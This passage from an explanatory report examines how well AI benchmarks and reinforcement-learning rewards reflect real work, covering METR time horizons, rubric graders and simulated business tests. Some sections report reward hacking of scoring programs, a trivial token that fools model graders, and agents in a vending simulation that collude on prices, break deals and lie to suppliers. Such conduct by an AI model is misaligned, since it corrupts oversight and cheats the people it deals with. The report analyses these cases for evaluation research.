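3. Each attempt gets a reward, usually 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
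4. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the outputs in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described one version of this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which Thomas Kwa cites in his note for METR as an example of the technique. The method compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, its "advantage" is

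Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

A positive advantage makes an attempt's output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. The advantages for eight attempts are as follows.

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
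| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success has a large effect on what the model learns. But if all the attempts fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing from the task, so the most useful training tasks are ones it can do some of the time. Benchmark makers look for tasks of nearly the same difficulty as these. Kwa says they mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years.

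DeepSeek started with a model that had learned only to continue text, and trained it with rewards from simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. During training, the model's score on AIME competition problems rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

Automatic scoring saves even more work in training than in testing. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 tasks with eight attempts each. A program can score all 80,000 attempts, but a lawyer who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 13,000 hours, or over six working years. The company also couldn't reuse the lawyer's scores, because once the model changes, it produces new attempts that need their own scores.

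A company can raise its SWE-bench score without training on the benchmark's own tasks, because it can train on thousands of similar ones built from bugs already fixed in other projects. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the statistics of METR's chart, says that developers are actively trying to improve on the type of task METR uses, and gives this as one reason the trend looks so regular.

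This training may also explain why coding progress sped up. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January update, time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. While that share is small, a company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning without raising its total budget much. Once the share is large, that spending can grow only about as fast as the budget. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since the reported doubling time of 3.6 months is also a tenfold increase per year.

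Reinforcement learning is one of several possible causes. Models' initial training also includes a great deal of code, and programmers are willing customers. But reinforcement learning is the cause most closely tied to automatic scoring. If it is responsible, ability should grow most slowly where checking is difficult or slow. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction. It may take years to find out whether the choice was good, and even then nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out.

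Slow checking can limit training even in software. DeepSeek reported that its finished model, R1, improved little on software engineering because evaluating those tasks took too long for large-scale reinforcement learning.

### Training on one thing and testing another

R1's large gain in mathematics carried over only weakly to software engineering and autonomy tasks. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, and trained it heavily on mathematics, short programming problems and other reasoning tasks. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about twice V3's 39.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, R1 scored 49.2% and V3 scored 42.0%. R1 did not do substantially better than V3 on METR's autonomy tasks.

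So a model can get far better at difficult problems with short answers but improve little at long tasks. The comparison may understate what R1 had learned, because DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 was worse than V3 at calling outside tools, and an agent can do very little without them.

In *SWE-RL* (2025), Wei and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to fix software bugs. The model received a bug report and the relevant code, and its reward depended on how closely its edit resembled a programmer's. The trained model fixed 41.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Its score on a mathematics test also rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, although this stage of training included no mathematics. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, its score rose by only about a third of a percentage point.

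The researchers also trained a version by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers instead of being rewarded for its own attempts. On average, that version got worse at tasks outside its training.

Huan and colleagues found a similar difference with mathematics in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not made comparable gains on other tasks, such as planning, answering science questions and following instructions. The researchers measured this by dividing a model's percentage improvement on other tasks by its percentage improvement in mathematics. If mathematics scores rise from 40 to 60 (50%) and other scores from 50 to 55 (10%), a fifth of the improvement has carried over. A negative result means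 the model got worse at the other tasks.

The open models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone by two methods. The version trained with reinforcement learning also improved on other tasks, while the version trained on another model's worked solutions often lost general abilities. Their analysis suggests this happened because training on the solutions changed the model's outputs across many subjects, whereas reinforcement learning mostly reinforced what the model already tended to write.

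Whether skills transfer therefore depends on the training method, the subject a model is trained on and the subject it is tested on. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), Hu and colleagues compared open models before and after reinforcement learning, and also trained models on single fields. In both cases, the models improved greatly on tasks similar to their training data, but the gains carried over inconsistently to other fields and could disappear in those that need a different pattern of reasoning. Gains transferred better between mathematics and code than from either to subjects such as law, finance or medicine.

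Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected 92,000 checkable problems in six fields and used them to train models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Mathematics, code and science improved easily even when the training problems came from another field. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved meaningfully only when the model trained on problems of the same kind. Of the six fields, answering questions about tables is perhaps the closest to ordinary office work.

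Cheng and colleagues link this to initial training, in which models see far more mathematics, code and science than puzzles or tables. On this view, reinforcement learning draws out abilities that a model already has in an unreliable form. Yue and colleagues (2025) made a stronger version of the argument in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model succeeds on a given problem with probability p, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

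pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them with many. Training had made correct answers more frequent without enabling the models to solve new kinds of problem.

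That conclusion may not hold for longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider mix of problems, and found that it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The disagreement matters for other kinds of work because, if training only makes existing abilities more reliable, coding practice will do little for a task that the model has hardly encountered, such as handling a particular company's insurance claims.

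The experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose developers don't publish their training mixtures. A larger model might learn more general habits, such as checking its work or trying another approach when one fails. Even in law and medicine, researchers mostly tested whether a model reached a known right answer. The experiments therefore show transfer from one kind of checkable task to another, and provide hardly any evidence about work without known right answers.

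### Code that passes the tests but isn't finished

Programming itself includes work that a test can't assess. In August 2025 METR published a comparison of automatic scoring with what it calls holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the whole result is good enough to use. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR's reviewers then examined code that had passed and found none that a project could have accepted without changes.

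The agent usually got the main function right, but its work had problems with test coverage, formatting and general code quality. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to make a passing solution acceptable, about a third of the time the whole task would take. The attempts could therefore still save time, though much less than you would expect from a 38% success rate. That rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, because there were only 18 tasks. It is more striking that none of the solutions was acceptable as submitted, but this result comes from one model, which is old by the standards of late 2026.

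A larger METR study followed in March 2026. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, Whitfill and colleagues asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, which maintainers merge if they accept it.) The maintainers said whether they would merge each change and, if not, whether the main reason was that it didn't work, broke other code or was of poor quality.

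Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either, so Whitfill and colleagues also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those. The researchers therefore divided each acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the models' acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below their test scores. With a gap of that size, an agent might pass the tests on 70% of tasks but produce acceptable work on only 46%. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, its time horizon for acceptable work would then be less than a third of its horizon for passing the tests.

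The acceptance rate also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. The researchers are much less certain of this result than of the gap itself. If it is right, neither the level of performance nor the rate of progress carries over fully from automatic to human judgement, even though the programs, bugs and models are the same.

As Whitfill and colleagues point out, the study doesn't show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer whose change is rejected can read the comments and revise it. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the gap may be smaller for newer ones. The results are better evidence of how much a test score leaves out than of how good current agents are.

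Reward hacking makes test scores even less reliable. METR reported in June 2025 that recent models were exploiting errors in its scoring programs to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models could identify this as something the user did not want, and they disavowed such strategies. Extra instructions might therefore not help much, since the cheating did not appear to come from a misunderstanding of the task. Rewarding a model during training for passing a faulty test makes this kind of cheating more likely.

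Agents have managed very long tasks when the test is thorough. *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, a blogger's discussion of METR's original paper, argues that the most important question about a month-long task is whether it has a test oracle, a reliable way to check whether an output is correct. It predicts that within five years models will complete half of the month-long tasks that have one. METR announced in April 2026 that agents could already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program. A rewrite has an unusually good oracle, because the original program gives the right output for any input.

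A program that checks an agent's work can guide the agent during the task as well as score the result. METR's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted impressive results on research-engineering tasks that gave the model accurate information about its performance. With that information, an agent can try many changes and keep whatever raises the score. An agent writing a strategy for a charity can also try many versions, but it gets no score for each one.

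Automatic scoring also affects the tasks. In a passage that Witkin quotes from its original paper, METR explains that the required format of solutions tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls this a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks, even within computer science. Hiring more reviewers for existing benchmarks would only partly correct this bias, because the tasks would still have been chosen for their clear answers.

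### Two judgement tasks from METR

The judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues included in METR's November 2026 update come from AI research. A researcher who can only solve well-defined problems needs someone else to decide which problems are worth solving.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The task is demanding because the designer has to choose an ability worth measuring, find a task that reveals it, and prevent an agent from getting a high score in some other way. The researchers design evaluations for a living, so their standard was close to that of the actual job. According to Newsroom America, METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

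The same account is more favourable about the newest models. METR describes the performance of models such as Claude Opus 5.5 on evaluation design as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the less favourable statement unless the bar is lower than practical usefulness or the two refer to different designs. METR's own wording, which is the better guide to what it found, implies clear progress in a year, but from a poor standard to a barely adequate one.

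Models did much better at writing the workplace exams in the Brookings study by del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, but a model can run most of that study's validity checks by itself. Whether an exam is worth giving to anyone is a separate question, much closer to the one METR's staff had to decide.

The other task was to score philosophical arguments, which models did worse than people. The models only had to assess text, so the result can't be due to trouble with tools or long series of steps. Philosophy also has no equivalent of running the code, so the only way to evaluate a score is to compare it with other people's judgement. An argument can be clear and well organised but rest on a premise that a careful reader would reject. This result is a reason to be cautious about using models to grade open-ended work.

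Two tasks are a very small sample of work that needs judgement, and both come from research. They provide little evidence about whether a model could decide which of two suppliers to trust. Nobody knows how far apart ratings such as "borderline above the bar" are, so the ratings don't give a rate of progress to compare with a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

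Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called METR's move towards more creative evaluations a welcome change. He told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work. OpenAI reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and those OpenAI's own employees assign. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret this gap.

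Part of the disagreement is about whether these tasks need a different ability or just more training. If they need an ability that reinforcement learning can't supply, faster progress in coding won't help. If the only obstacle is the lack of a reward, companies may be able to invent one.

### Rewards from rubrics and model graders

Companies and researchers have been trying to do this by having one model grade another. The grader often works from a rubric, which is a checklist that says what a good answer should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version in which each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the share of the total weight that an answer earns:

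reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_n c_n) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for a memo on an office lease gives 5 points for finding the notice period, 3 for noticing that the tenant has unlimited liability, and 1 for staying under two pages. A one-page memo that finds the notice period but misses the liability earns 6 of 9 points, or 0.67. The training software can use this score as it would use the result of a software test.

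Rubrics greatly change the cost of using a lawyer, as in the earlier example, because an expert writes the criteria once and a model can then apply them to any number of attempts. Writing the criteria can take a lot of work. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, 262 doctors helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, almost ten for each. OpenAI found that a model applying the criteria agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

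Training on rubrics has raised benchmark scores. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, it scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a grader that gave each answer only an overall rating. Huang and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), applied the idea to writing and other open-ended tasks. Their 30-billion-parameter model improved by 5.2% on open-ended benchmarks after training on about 5,000 examples, and they report that it kept its general and reasoning abilities.

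Checkable tasks may also help to improve graders. Moonshot AI's report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that compares its own answers to open-ended requests using rubrics. Moonshot keeps training the model as a grader on tasks with checkable answers, hoping this will also make it a better judge of everything else. If this works, coding and mathematics tasks can improve the model's work in other fields by improving the grader, even when practice in coding doesn't carry over directly.

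The difficulty is that a grader's score is only a substitute for quality, and training puts pressure on every difference between the two. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large grading model stand in for human judgement and trained language models against smaller graders that imitated it. The score from the small grader kept rising, while the "true" score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they found that the true score followed

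R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point (precisely, the square root of a statistical distance between their outputs), and α and β depend on the grader. This β has nothing to do with the slope in METR's formula. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, true quality peaks when d is about 2.7, and by 7.4 it has fallen back to where it started. Larger graders, and graders trained on more data, delayed the decline.

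Some of the flaws in graders that training can exploit are very simple. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found that graders that compare an answer with a correct one often accepted a single colon, or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. They had noticed the problem when a model in training stopped solving problems and produced only such openings. Training a grader on examples of the trick made it much more resistant, but this works only for tricks that somebody has found. Moonshot's rubrics for Kimi K2 similarly penalise answers that begin by praising the user or that explain how good the answer is.

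Subtler faults are harder to rule out. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi finds the model excellent at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what someone has asked for. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, supported by mostly negative reactions from others, and he doesn't know how OpenAI trained the model. But it is what one would expect if a company trained a model too hard against imperfect graders.

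A rubric also covers only what its author thought of in advance. That may be enough for a lease memo, where experts largely agree about what matters, as they do for much professional work. A rubric is less suitable for grading the design of an evaluation, because part of a good design's value comes from the designer noticing something nobody had thought to list. And when results take years to appear, graders can use a rubric to score how plausible a plan is, but not whether it will succeed.

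Scores on a rubric benchmark can't show how well rubric training works, because a model may have trained on similar rubrics with a similar grader. Better evidence would come from experts who judge finished work without using the training criteria. METR's ratings of evaluation designs roughly fit this description, and they improved over the year. Rubric training, skills carried over from coding, or larger models could explain the improvement, and outsiders can't separate these causes while companies keep their training methods secret.

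## Missing context, unclear goals and other people

Coding benchmarks leave out work that a program can't score, and they also leave out some of the conditions people work under. Employees usually know things about their organisation that nobody has written into the task. Goals may be vague or change partway through, and other people may want something different or have information the worker needs. Researchers have measured how much each of these conditions lowers success, often by changing only the conditions of programming tasks.

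### What an insider already knows

Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. For example, a program's maintainer may recognise a bug from similar past ones and know which file to open and whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR designed its benchmark tasks to need little such context.

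To test work that does need it, the team took five recent issues (bug reports and requests) from one of its own code repositories. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so there were six tasks. The team recorded how long the maintainers took, and had outside contractors attempt four tasks. Maintainers reviewed the work as they would a colleague's. They scored it 1 if they could merge it unchanged, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong. The last column shows the average score of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024.

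| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that crashes | 5 min | 81 min | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second job from the double issue | 5 min | 69 min | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and one of them still produced work that nobody could merge without changes. (The contractor on the third task worked on a slightly different version.)

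The agents' results fit the contractors' times better. Kwa and colleagues put o1's time horizon at about 39 minutes. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, o1's predicted average success rate on these four tasks is 80% based on the maintainers' times and 33% based on the contractors' times. Its average score was 43%. This is a rough test because it uses only four tasks and the scores include partial credit, but the comment-writing task shows the problem clearly. A maintainer needed five minutes for it, and the three models METR tried failed all of their attempts, about 30 in total.

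The contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, and one had to ask what a particular program was. The models could use the tools but had trouble with the wider codebase.

METR's hours therefore measure how long a task takes a newcomer. If an insider is 5 to 18 times as fast, tasks that take a capable outsider two hours take an insider only 7 to 24 minutes, so reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of an employee's work overstates what the agent replaces. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours of an insider's work. Four comparisons from one repository aren't enough to establish a general conversion rate. A newcomer's time is also the right comparison for some work, such as a freelance job for a new client.

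A constant ratio between insiders and newcomers would delay agents by nine to seventeen months, at one doubling every four months, but wouldn't slow their rate of progress. The ratio might also shrink as agents improve. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as their milestone partly because new employees start to be useful at around that point, and an agent that can work through a month-long task might learn a codebase as new employees do. Nobody has yet shown that agents can do this, and an agent can't read what colleagues have only told each other in person.

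Checking the work also takes context. When different maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. A maintainer's review took 3.5 minutes on average. If an agent succeeds half the time on a job that takes the maintainer five minutes, the maintainer would spend an average of six minutes per job, 3.5 on the review and 2.5 on redoing failed work. Reviews of easy issues were usually quicker than average, so the loss may be smaller, but the agent would save little time at best.

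### How METR scored messiness

Kwa and colleagues read through agents' failed attempts and noticed that the agents had particular trouble with untidy tasks. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file that explained how to use a piece of software, but the agents typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after getting errors.

To measure this, the team listed 16 features of real work that it expected to make tasks harder for agents. Two contractors and a researcher marked each feature as present or absent in the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and the number present is the task's messiness score. The features fall roughly into four groups:

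- **Consequences:** the agent has a limited supply of something, can make a mistake it can't undo, or can't easily start again.
- **Unclear goals:** the instructions don't fully explain the scoring, the product must serve a purpose they only imply, or the agent has no ready way to check its answer.
- **Changing surroundings:** the environment changes by itself, the agent can't easily tell what caused an effect, an opponent exploits weak play, or several things need coordinating at once.
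- **Other features:** the task comes from real life, has an unusual constraint, requires the agent to look for information, needs a human scorer, or requires the agent to modify or improve itself (two separate features).

An implied purpose is easy to miss. If someone asks for a small language model with a certain accuracy, a model that takes a minute to produce each word may meet both requirements but would be too slow to use.

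The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16. Among tasks that take people equally long, each additional point went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, so a task with a score of 7 would on average have a success rate 40 points lower than one with a score of 2. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success rates that length did not. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so some of the decline in METR's main curve may come from messiness rather than length.

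Agents improved at a similar rate on tidier and messier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves of the suite between January 2023 and May 2025. Equal gains in percentage points don't mean exactly equal gains in ability, but the difference is small here. A rise from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by nine, and a rise from 40% to 80% multiplies them by six.

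The researchers acknowledge that the score is biased. They chose features that seemed likely to be hard for the models of the time, so the score may exaggerate the effect of messiness and may apply less well to much older or newer models.

Making a task messier can also slow people down without making it harder for an agent. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of research papers, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and stopped saying which report to look in. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", but the name used in the document was "ARA report". The agent often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the instructions didn't name the report, it searched more widely.

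### The dispute over realism

Witkin uses the same messiness data to argue that METR's tasks are unrealistic. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he says this should have been METR's main result because those tasks are closer to real work. METR's own list of differences from real work, which he quotes, also includes environments that stay the same unless the agent changes them. METR avoided tasks where mistakes have serious consequences partly to save money, because people would have failed them more often and METR would have had to pay for more attempts.

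The 30% figure reflects length as well as messiness, because the messier tasks are also longer. On tasks shorter than an hour, success in the messier half had risen by 40 percentage points by May 2025, so it must have reached at least 40%. Witkin is right that the headline horizons overstate the level of ability on more realistic tasks. But the gains were similar in both halves, which suggests that the rate of progress holds when tasks are somewhat messier. This counts against his broader claim that the chart shows almost nothing.

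No task in the suite scored above 8 for messiness, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The comparison is therefore only between tidy tasks and slightly less tidy ones, and the effect of greater messiness is unknown. If success kept falling by 8 percentage points for each point of messiness, a success rate of 50% at average messiness would fall to zero at a score of about 9. The decline can't stay that steep up to 15, but METR has no data on where it flattens.

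Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that even the messiness score gives little weight to dealing with other people. Only two of its 16 features, real-time coordination and an opponent who exploits mistakes, could involve another person, and a task involving only computer programs can have both. The article also says that probably no task requires searching something like a large company's internal network for information missing from the instructions. Lee notes that in real workplaces, tasks are often connected and goals can change during a project.

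### The same request in pieces

Matched comparisons give better evidence about the effect of other people, because the task stays the same and only the conversation changes. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. One school problem asks how long a boy will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, and gives the numbers in later messages. A language model plays the user and chooses which piece to reveal next.

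The researchers gave 15 models the requests in three forms: the original, a list of its pieces given all at once, and the pieces given one at a time. On the lists, models did 95% as well as on the originals, so rewording the requests hardly mattered. When the pieces came one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the originals. Every model, even the strongest, did worse on every kind of task.

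| Task | GPT-4.1, original | GPT-4.1, in pieces | Gemini 2.5 Pro, original | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97 | 73 | 97 | 68 |
| Write a database query | 93 | 46 | 97 | 44 |
| Give commands to other software | 95 | 63 | 98 | 36 |
| Solve a school maths problem | 92 | 71 | 90 | 64 |
| Write a caption for a table | 55 | 29 | 55 | 46 |
| Summarise documents | 27 | 13 | 31 | 25 |

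The first three tasks are programming or close to it. A coding benchmark that states every requirement in advance can therefore overstate how well a model will do even for a programmer who explains the job a little at a time.

Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times to find out whether the models had become less capable or just less consistent. They used the 90th percentile of the ten scores to measure a model's best-case performance, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles to measure its unreliability. Best-case performance fell by only 16% on average, but unreliability more than doubled. For the same request, a good run and a bad run were typically 50 points apart.

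The models tended to answer before they had all the details, fill the gaps with guesses and then build on the wrong answer. Reasoning models did no better than others. In a smaller experiment with two OpenAI models, even splitting a request into two messages caused the problem. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the full request, 59% when the request came in pieces, and 77% when a final message restated everything, so restating the details recovered about half of the loss.

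Laban and Hayashi think the drop is probably larger in real conversations, because their simulated user always supplies everything the model needs and stays on topic. But the design is unusually harsh in other ways. The models weren't told that more details were coming, and the simulated user reveals only one fact per message, which real users seldom do.

### Whether newer models still lose track

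They do, though by less. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with 627 requests and five models. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between complete requests and requests in pieces was 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5, 19 for GPT-4o, 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for Qwen3-14B. (The 39% in the earlier study is a relative drop, so it isn't comparable with these figures.)

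When requests came in pieces, GPT-5.6 Luna's score dropped about 30% less than that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and Grok 4.5's dropped about 15% less. That is a modest improvement for a period in which the longest software horizons grew from minutes to half a day or more, although the two measures aren't on the same scale. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop of the models tested, but Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete requests. The test included no Claude or GPT-6 model.

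Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies lead it to wrong answers. They replayed the users' messages from finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write only the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points on writing commands to other software but fell by 13 points on writing code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping.

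Training may fix much of this. The models in *Found in Conversation* (2026) did at least 31% worse when requests came in pieces, and training on such conversations recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. But a program could check the answers to these tasks, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks like that. Conversations with a client who can't yet say what she wants are harder to simulate and score.

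The drop also depends on what the later messages contain. *FronTalk* (2026) compares building a website over several messages with building it from one combined request, and finds no consistent difference. GPT-4o did better with several messages, while Qwen3-Coder-480B did better with one. A request for a menu and a later request for a search box are each fairly complete, whereas the snowball problem can't be solved until the last number arrives. The models still often overwrote an existing feature when they should have added the new one beside it.

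Real conversations are harder to compare, because follow-up questions differ from first ones. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses questions that real patients asked. GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on first questions to 59 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58 to 50. Some of that fall may be because the follow-up questions were harder.

### Customers who have to do something

In Laban and Hayashi's test, the user eventually volunteers every detail, but office workers often have to notice what is missing and ask for it. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tests agents on business tasks in Salesforce's customer-management software. In one version, the agent must answer the first request directly. In another, it can question a simulated user, so that version also tests whether the agent asks the right questions.

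Sometimes the customer also has to act. A phone company's agent can look up an account, but only the customer can restart her phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) tests this with telecom tasks in which the agent and a simulated customer each have their own tools. It also includes a version without the customer, to separate failures of reasoning from failures of communication. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer.

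The results of these tests depend on how realistic the simulated customers are. A language model may be more patient or more precise than a person whose flight has just been cancelled. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures how differently human and simulated users behave on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. It also notes that later audits found errors in the tasks and scoring of the benchmark these tasks come from, which is an earlier version of Barres and Dong's. Simulated users are good enough to show that conversation causes extra failures, but the drop in performance could be quite different in a real call centre.

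### Running a small shop

Running a shop involves at least six of METR's 16 messy features: money can run out, the owner can't undo a bad order, demand changes on its own, suppliers exploit a poor negotiator, the cause of a fall in sales may be unclear, and the owner has to seek out information. *Vending-Bench* (2025) uses a simulated vending machine to test whether agents can keep such a business going. Each job is very simple and takes a person little time, but agents often got worse over long runs, which human task length alone would not predict.

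Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since made it harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent now runs the business for a simulated year and has to deal with delays and with dishonest or difficult suppliers. Its score is the average of five runs. Because the score is an amount of money instead of a success rate, it can't be converted into a time horizon.

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on the same simulated street in San Francisco, where they could email one another under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*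 (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

The agents could clearly bargain and keep a business running for a simulated year. But when the score counts only money, agents can gain by breaking promises unless the simulated suppliers and rivals punish them for it. A real shopkeeper who did the same could lose suppliers, and agreeing on prices with competitors is illegal in the United States. The balance is therefore weak evidence of whether an owner could leave the shop to the agent. It also isn't comparable with scores from the version without competitors.

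A more recent test, *AutoVend* (October 2026), compares five agents with a simple program that controls stock by fixed rules. Each agent manages 20 machines in places such as factories, campuses and offices. The machines share a warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money and takes time. Four of the five agents did worse than the program. Making a profit in a simulation is therefore weak evidence of business skill unless the agent also beats the cheap software that a company could use instead.

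Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude run a real shop, in an experiment called Project Vend. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) describes how Claude researched suppliers, answered customers, set prices and managed stock in the first phase, but failed to make a profit. Its mistakes added up, and customers exploited its willingness to give discounts. The business did better in the second phase, which used a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles to divide the work. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the better model and how much from how people reorganised the shop around it.

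## Benchmarks built from other occupations

Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks that each cover many occupations, with tasks that take people hours or days and end in a finished piece of work. Four of the main ones are GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents and JobBench. Their top scores in the first seven months of 2026 ranged from 16% to 83%, and much of that spread exists because their makers chose tasks and defined success differently.

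### GDPval: a contest with a professional

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations for OpenAI's *GDPval*, a benchmark named after gross domestic product (GDP). They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, such as manufacturing, finance and health care. Within each sector, they looked for the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. GPT-4o classified each occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or non-digital, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital, with frequent and important tasks given more weight. The 44 occupations selected together earn about $3 trillion a year.

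GDPval's list of occupations includes managers and registered nurses, whose key skills METR had found missing from the benchmarks in its study. But GDPval covers only the part of their work that produces a computer file. It leaves out physical tasks, conversations between people, and tasks that require proprietary software or depend heavily on unwritten knowledge.

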